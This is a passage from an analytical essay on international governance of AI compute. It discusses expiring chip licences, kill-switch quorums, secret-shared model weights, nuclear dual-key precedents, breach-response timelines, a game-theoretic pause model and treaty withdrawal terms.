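Members could vote for a stricter ruleset, but a chip's owner might not install it. The owner could also block a remote signal to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires, so that the chip stops unless someone renews it.

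*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each version of the ruleset last for a limited time, such as three months. All the major powers would have to sign a new version. If they couldn't agree, a majority could extend the old one, so that no single government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, a government could cheat by signing a stricter version in public and secretly extending the looser one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority of signatures makes this harder. With only three powers, however, two could refuse an extension and demand concessions from the third.

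A three-month training licence would be too long, because the ninety-day run in the earlier example could finish before the licence expired. With a weekly licence, the same hundred thousand chips could perform at most about $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP before the members had to sign again, which is still slightly more than training the first GPT-4 took. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through one-way links, which let licences in but no data out.

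### How far the hardware has come

No government could use such a system today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms in April. It put off-switches built into chips and flexHEG verification in the second-lowest category, for technically plausible ideas without working prototypes. It put having several governments approve training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". For this mechanism, nobody had built a prototype or settled how to manage the keys or what should happen if a signatory didn't answer.

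Replacing the chips already in use would also take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the devices to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones at the frontier sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. The designers had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

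Chip location tracking is closer to use. The American Chip Security Act would require companies to check for smuggling, and its supporters want chips to report their location. An industry association called the requirements potentially infeasible. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

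A House committee approved the bill in March by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require remote off-switches. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It had not yet become law. The bill might speed up work on secure chips, but it would serve American export policy and would not give any other government a key.

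### Stopping and starting a joint project

Forethought proposes two technical safeguards for its "Intelsat for AGI". Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, who could unlock them only if two thirds agreed. Both are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, since half of the data centres would be on its territory. Neither safeguard appears in Forethought's draft treaty text.

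If each founder could use a kill switch alone, one government would be enough to stop the project, but six would have to agree to unlock a model. This makes sense if a wrongful start could be catastrophic and a wrongful stop would only cost time. But wrongful stops would be common. If each of nine holders had a 2 percent chance of causing one in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

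$$1 - 0.98^9 \approx 17\%.$$

Requiring a second holder greatly reduces this. The table also shows the chance that the holders would stop a real danger, assuming each has a 50 percent chance of recognising it and acting.

| Holders needed to stop | Wrongful stop in a year | Real danger stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 99.8% |
| Two | 1.3% | 98% |
| Three | 0.06% | 91% |
| Four | 0.002% | 75% |

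In this example, requiring two holders to agree to a stop prevents most wrongful stops and hardly weakens the protection. The benefit would be smaller in practice if allies tended to make the same mistakes. Members could also let one holder stop a run for three days and require a second holder's agreement for anything longer. With nine holders, they would lose about half a day a year to wrongful stops by holders acting alone.

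A switch that sends a stop signal won't work if the host cuts the cable, so the founders would need licences that expire unless members renew them. The number of members needed to stop the chips then determines how many must sign each renewal. If any one of nine members can stop the chips by refusing to renew, all nine have to sign. If it takes two members to stop them, eight have to sign.

That makes missed deadlines a problem. Suppose each government misses 1 percent of its weekly deadlines through mistakes or technical faults. If all nine have to sign, the chips will stop by accident four or five times a year. If eight signatures are enough, they will stop by accident only once every five or six years. So with licences, too, it is better if stopping the chips takes two members rather than one.

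### Dividing the weights

The project could encrypt the file of model weights and divide the key among the founders, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Cutting the file itself into nine pieces would work poorly, because each founder would hold part of the model and the loss of one piece would damage the whole.

For example, suppose the project splits a key among three members so that any two can recover it. If the key is 7, the project picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line $y = 7 + 3x$. It gives the members the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders and much larger numbers. If recovering the key required six of nine members,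 the project would use a curve that six points determine.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes but only one of the nine shares. It could decide ordinary matters alone but would need five allies to open a model, and the other eight could open the model without it. An American government that insisted on a majority of the votes would probably also object to this arrangement.

Dividing the key protects a model only while it is in storage. The chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model or train it further, and whoever controls the building could then try to copy them. One successful copy would make the divided key useless. The founders would therefore still need flexHEGs or something similar, so that the chips decrypt the weights only inside a secure enclosure.

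### Objections to locking the decision in

Members that needed control next year would have to work with existing chips, almost none of which have these devices. They could gather the chips in monitored buildings and cut the power if necessary, which works with any chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this as a reliable last resort. Of the eight proposals it compares, four include kill switches and four require approval before training, but only one calls for gathering the chips in monitored sites. Petrie and Aarne think that within one to three years engineers could also develop seals, cameras and enclosures that reveal tampering.

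These measures cover only the chips members know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had identified the facilities that housed 15 percent of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors could find many more. But a state that hid old chips could train on them without anyone's signature.

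A host state could also seize a site by force. If the technology worked, its soldiers would capture an encrypted model and chips that would stop working within a week. But the state's best engineers would then have the hardware and plenty of time to try to break its protections. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who get past a chip's security check by disturbing the chip's voltage as it verifies a signature. Ansari argues that enclosures should aim to reveal tampering, because protection against every attack is unrealistic. The lock would then give the other members a warning and some time to respond, but it could not guarantee that the host would fail.

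The most serious objection to using identical chips everywhere is that they could share a flaw. A state that discovered the flaw might remove the limits on its own chips while everyone else's stayed in place. If new software needed every major power's signature, that state could also block the repair. *International Security Applications* (the flexHEG study above) gives this risk as a reason major states might reject binding rulesets. It suggests that an agreement may be more stable if chips only report what they do, because the other members could drop their own limits as soon as they detected a breach.

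Members can reduce the risk in several ways. Rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor, and the chip would work only if both processors gave the same answer. Inspectors could take apart one chip in a thousand, which would give them a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of a thousand sabotaged chips. The software could come with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple, who uses the name Davidad online, cites an American military research project that he says produced software without exploitable bugs. But such a proof doesn't cover the physical enclosure, which is harder to test. A quorum of six also prevents the state that found the flaw from blocking the repair on its own.

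Rules enforced by chips are also harder to correct than written rules. If a written limit accidentally blocks harmless medical research, an official can grant an exception the same day, but researchers using a locked chip have to wait for signatures. Some designs would let chips fall back on a basic set of permitted computations if the members can't agree. This protects users from a deadlock, but Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in that fallback without the users' cooperation.

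A lower quorum for small corrections would help, as long as the chip itself capped their size. For example, five members might be able to change a limit by up to 10 percent, while a larger change needed six. The members would also have to restrict how often five of them could do this, since eight increases of 10 percent would more than double the limit.

These objections favour using chips that report rather than enforce for the first few years. Members could test the keys, expiry dates and repairs while each government still carried out the decisions itself. They would have reason to move to binding locks if they came to trust the devices and feared that a breach would succeed before they could respond.

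### The comparison with nuclear keys

Ansari compares approval by several governments to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. That rule usually protects one government against a rogue officer. Dual-key control, in which two governments share control of a weapon, is a closer comparison.

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles from bases in England. A British officer needed one key to launch a missile, and an American officer needed another to arm its warhead. In the terms used above, $n$ and $k$ were both two, so launching an armed missile required both governments.

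The United States also placed nuclear weapons with other allies. Members of Congress who visited European bases in 1960 worried that little more than an American guard stood between some of these weapons and allied forces. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for them. The locks made American control less dependent on guards, but only the United States held the codes. Technical controls therefore do not by themselves give governments a shared decision.

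Dual-key control suited weapons that both governments hoped never to use. If a key was missing, the missile stayed in its shelter, which did little harm on an ordinary day. A training run, however, needs continued permission for weeks or months, and every interruption costs money. The two governments were also allies with a common enemy, while the keys to AI training might belong to rivals who gain from each other's delays. Both governments also had nuclear weapons outside the arrangement, so it never limited their total forces. A joint limit on training would fail if its members had large numbers of chips outside the system.

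The comparison is weakest for model weights, because a thief who extracts them from a single compromised chip can make any number of copies while the original stays in place and all nine founders still hold their keys. Someone who stole a Thor warhead would have had only one, and its owners would have noticed that it was gone.

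## Acting in time and handling breach and withdrawal

Whether a member steals model weights, hides a training run or openly leaves, the others have to act before it gains an advantage they cannot undo. This means that

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{breakout}}.$$

### How quickly members have to act

Detection time runs from the start of a breach until the other members have evidence of it. They then need time to decide what to do and for the response to take effect, so fast detection is of little use if the response takes a year. A 1989 US government paper on verifying START, which Gan cites, similarly separated collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time.

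Suppose a secret programme needs 26 weeks to gain a decisive lead, and the other members notice it after 12. They give the accused government a week to explain itself, then vote to inspect. The inspection takes two weeks. They then vote on a response, which needs six weeks to work. This adds up to 21 weeks before counting the votes, which leaves five weeks for both. Whether the response works in time therefore depends on how often the council meets.

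| When the council can vote | Time from breach to working response | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| Within three days | About 22 weeks | Yes |
| Every 4 weeks | 23 to 27 weeks | In three cases out of four |
| Every 13 weeks | 32 to 45 weeks | Never |

The quarterly council is too slow even if it meets on the day the accused government answers, because the inspectors' findings then have to wait another 11 weeks for the next meeting. Members could avoid this second vote by authorising the response in advance, on condition that inspectors confirm the breach. Even then, a quarterly council would act in time in fewer than four cases out of ten. Permanent representatives who can vote within days would help more.

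### Why a pause gets harder to enforce

This example assumes a fixed breakout time of 26 weeks, but Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that breakout time shrinks during an honest pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capability research and continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, it advances through its own work and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader.

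Let $G_0$ be the gap in capability, $a$ the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and $\delta$ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. When the gap is $G$, it shrinks by $a + \delta G$ a month. The follower therefore reaches the leader's frozen frontier after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2 percent of it a month and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points. The follower gains 16.6 points in the first month, and at that speed it would catch up in six months. But it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so it needs 12.

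Computing power keeps growing while both countries honour the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would be twice as fast after a year. In the example, $a$ rises to 6.8 and the catch-up time falls to about eight months, although the gap is still 100 points. Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up during the catch-up, gives the figures in this table.

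| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The last column comes from a game in which each country receives 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out without being stopped receives 3.2. If the other catches it in time and restarts its own programme, both are back in the race and the cheat receives 1. With a probability $p$ of being caught in time, cheating does not pay if

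$$(1-p)\times 3.2 + p \times 1 \le 2.5,$$

which means that $p$ must be at least 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, members have to spend more on monitoring to keep $p$ that high. After month 18.9 the cost is greater than the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing, and both would rather race. If restarting takes one month, cooperation ends in month 14.8, and if it takes two months, in month 10.9.

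A 32 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, but 68 percent of any breakouts that happened would succeed. A government that fears a catastrophe would want a higher chance of detection. On Gan's figures, catching nine out of ten breakouts would impose a burden of about 5.2 on each country from the first day, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

Plan A proposes a five-year pause. If we extend Gan's equations to the last month of that pause, the leader would have about a month to stop the follower from catching up, or about five days if the follower had as much computing power as the leader. The fast council in the earlier example needs 22 weeks, so it would be too slow after about 27 months. Detection deadlines that are safe when a treaty begins therefore have to get shorter each year.

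Members could choose a shorter pause, but they would lose much of the benefit. In Gan's model, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A mutual pause of 12 months lowers this to 27 percent, and a pause of 24 months to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its programme. If the other country's programme continues, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

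### How much depends on Gan's assumptions

Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but a treaty could limit it. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips to prevent any member from building up capacity for a rapid breakout. If computing power stopped growing, the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up at the end of a five-year pause. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would end in month 10.9 even without a delay in restarting. A production cap may therefore help sustain a long pause more than additional inspectors would. However, the draft makes the cap optional, and either the United States or China could block it.

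The model also assumes that the follower can use its whole research capacity in secret. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Under Gan's equations, a follower using only the other 1 percent would need about 25 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause. If it began five years later, it would need between six and seven months, because total computing power would have grown a thousandfold and 1 percent of it would be ten times the original total. Even these times are probably too short, since diffusion in the model raises the follower's capability whether or not it has enough chips to use what it learns.

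A member could instead expel the inspectors and use all its chips. It would advance much faster, but everyone would know at once. Under good inspections, a cheat must therefore choose between speed and secrecy, whereas Gan's follower has both.

It is also unclear whether catching up would change the outcome. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance if it let the follower disable the leader's data centres.

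Deterrence has another problem if governments believe a race is as dangerous as the scenario behind the model suggests. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race and face an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so its threat to do so is not credible. In Gan's calculation, safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4. A treaty for governments that fear AI this much needs penalties other than a new race.

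Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the particular payoffs or the cost of monitoring, so month 18.9 is only an illustration. The general result is more robust than that date. If chips accumulate during a pause, members will have less time to answer a breach, even though neither side has trained a better model.

### Responding to a suspected breach

Real monitors, unlike Gan's, will sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 100 data centres every month, and each check has a 1 percent chance of wrongly suggesting a breach. This produces about 12 false alarms a year. If a real breach happens once in ten years and a check has a 90 percent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 130 is real. If a second, independent check of the same quality confirms the alarm, the chance that it is real rises to 40 percent. Confirmation by a third such check raises it to 98 percent.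 Members should therefore begin with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and take harsher ones as the evidence improves.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains such a sequence, mainly in Articles XI and XII:

1. A government that suspects a breach sends a query to the accused state and informs the Director-General and the council. The accused state has to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
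2. If the answer does not settle the matter, the council can share what it knows, collect more documents and hold closed technical meetings.
3. The council can call for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The accused state has 24 hours to let in inspectors whom both sides have approved. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. Members could also suspend chip deliveries or access to shared models.
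5. As a last resort, states may take "protective actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres.

The timetable is fast enough for the earlier example, but the middle steps may fail when they are most needed. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre or a finding that it broke the rules. A state with credible evidence can take protective action without the council's approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. So if China blocked an inspection, the United States would have no approved step between asking questions and using force, apart from its own sanctions.

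The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. A council of two could let each member order a limited number of inspections of the other each year. The draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would prevent harassment.

Escalation could begin by mistake at several points. A ministry may miss the 36-hour deadline because it has to consult the army, and the other side may take its silence for guilt. Foreign officials searching vehicles outside a military data centre could clash with its guards. The draft also permits action against a state that "imminently intends" to break the ban, so a large order of chips or cooling equipment might look like sufficient evidence. It asks states to try sanctions and other measures first, except in an emergency, but when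 breakout time is only a month, almost any serious suspicion will look like one.

A state that launches a cyberattack has to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it may wait until security permits. Until then the other government does not know who attacked or how far the attacker will go. It could also mistake an ordinary power failure for sabotage and retaliate.

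Under the draft, members agree not to treat measured protective actions as provocative, but a government whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to keep that promise. Scher and colleagues cite the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so Article XII is much more credible against smaller states than against the two countries with most of the chips.

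Members could make mistakes less likely by requiring a disputed data centre to shut down as soon as one of them sends a query, and to stay off until inspectors have finished. They could see its electricity use fall from outside. Any breach would make no progress while they investigated, and an innocent state would lose a few weeks of work at one site. If a state refused to shut the site down, its refusal would give the others a clearer reason to suspend benefits than a suspicious satellite photograph would.

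### How states have left treaties

Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member judges for itself whether the events were serious enough, but it has to give notice, and several treaties also require it to explain what the events were.

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
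|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed its decision, and withdrew in 2003 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

(Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but its Article X sets three.)

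The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. As Finke recounts, President George W. Bush justified the American withdrawal by arguing that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse and that the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against future attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. Bush did not cite a Russian breach as a reason for leaving. A government could similarly leave an AI agreement by pointing to a threat from a country that never joined.

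North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed that the withdrawal took effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and neither the legal dispute nor the sanctions that followed stopped its programme. If a state may interrupt a notice period and resume it years later, the other members cannot count on having the full period to respond. An AI agreement should restart the full period with each new notice.

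Russia suspended its participation in New START rather than withdrawing, although the treaty had no clause that allowed suspension. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they were still observing the numerical limits. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington accused Russia of violating the inspection rules but never of exceeding the limits. According to Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, American intelligence could judge Russia's compliance on its own.

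Limits on training would be less likely to survive a suspension of inspections, because satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. An AI agreement should therefore specify what happens if a member stops inspections without withdrawing. For example, the other members could treat this as notice of withdrawal and begin their preparations that day.

New START ended because it expired. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, as The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) recounts. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never officially replied, according to Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov.

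When New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed they needed new talks soon, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). They reportedly also made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries had no arms control and no dialogue. The handshake deal left each side to guess what the other would consider drastic, a weakness it shares with tacit restraint.

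### How easy it should be to leave

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, based on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement that had been far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started building a site for them, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction of a very large frontier data centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier site in about four. A longer notice period could keep members in the agreement while the outsider caught up.

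Most of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied require more notice than Finke's four months, which is at the 28th percentile. Finke's figure would have to change if construction became faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

This argument considers only what a departing member needs. The others need time to respond, and notice helps them because they no longer have to detect anything. In the example at the start of this section, they would need a few days to decide on a response and six weeks to carry it out, so four months would be more than enough, provided the departing state accepts inspections until the last day. If it expels the inspectors when it gives notice, it can use the four months as a head start. Uninterrupted inspections therefore matter more than whether the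 notice period is four months or six.

A government may agree to join because it can easily leave. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to gain 2 from a ten-year limit or to lose 4 because AI turns out to be safe. If it cannot leave, it expects to lose 1 and refuses to sign. If it can discover its mistake and leave after two years, the possible loss falls to 0.8, and it expects to gain 0.6. Finke adds that a government that cannot lawfully leave is more likely to violate the agreement.

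But the possibility of exit can also start a race before anyone has left. In the assurance game described earlier, each side pauses only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If an easy exit lowers each side's confidence from 80 to 60 percent, both will race. Each side may also stockpile chips in case the other leaves, which shortens breakout time and gives both another reason to worry.

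Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by making withdrawal slow and expensive. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains exposed to protective actions after it leaves. They also mention two further options, which are switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and data centres in third countries, where other members could seize the equipment.

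These terms would discourage a state from leaving in order to race, but Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to accept them. The terms also give an unhappy member a reason to cheat in secret, since leaving openly would mean losing all its large clusters. North Korea's example suggests that a determined state would keep the equipment anyway.

A compromise is to make withdrawal legally easy but useless for gaining a head start. A member could leave on four months' notice without proving that anything extraordinary had happened. During those four months it would accept inspections and add no chips, and the other members could prepare to restart on the day the notice expired. A government that had changed its mind about the danger could accept these terms. The terms would not stop a state determined to race, but that state would start from a known position and at the same time as everyone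 else.

### Signs that joint control is failing

Members will usually have some warning before a formal withdrawal. New START's inspections, for example, stopped nearly six years before its limits expired. The most useful warning signs are ones members can count, because a government that wants the agreement to survive may be slow to admit that it is in trouble.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | When to worry |
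|---|---|---|
| Late declarations | Understaffed ministries | The delays are getting longer, or one rival is late and the other has begun to copy it |
| Repeated emergency extensions | A technical question that needs more study | Members renew a temporary limit several times because they cannot agree on a permanent one |
| Unexplained chip purchases | Replacements or more customers | Total computing power grows faster than declared use |
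| Disputes over definitions | New training methods that fit no existing category | A member claims the exemption first and asks for a ruling later |

A late submission is weak evidence by itself that a state is leaving an agreement. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new climate plans by September 2025, although the plans were due that February. Most of the others remained in the agreement. An AI regime could tolerate far less delay, because a training run may last only three months.

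Emergency extensions can make a regime look stronger than it is. If the Director-General in Scher and colleagues' draft issued the same 30-day emergency order every month, the limit would stay in place without the two governments' agreement, but it would lapse the first time a Director-General did not renew it.

Chip purchases deserve the most attention because they shorten breakout time even when they are lawful and fully declared. Under Gan's assumptions, if a member's computing power quadruples during a pause, its own research could be about twice as fast when it restarts. Members should recalculate breakout time whenever the declared stock grows by, say, a tenth. If their procedure for answering a breach has become too slow, they have to speed it up or stop adding chips.
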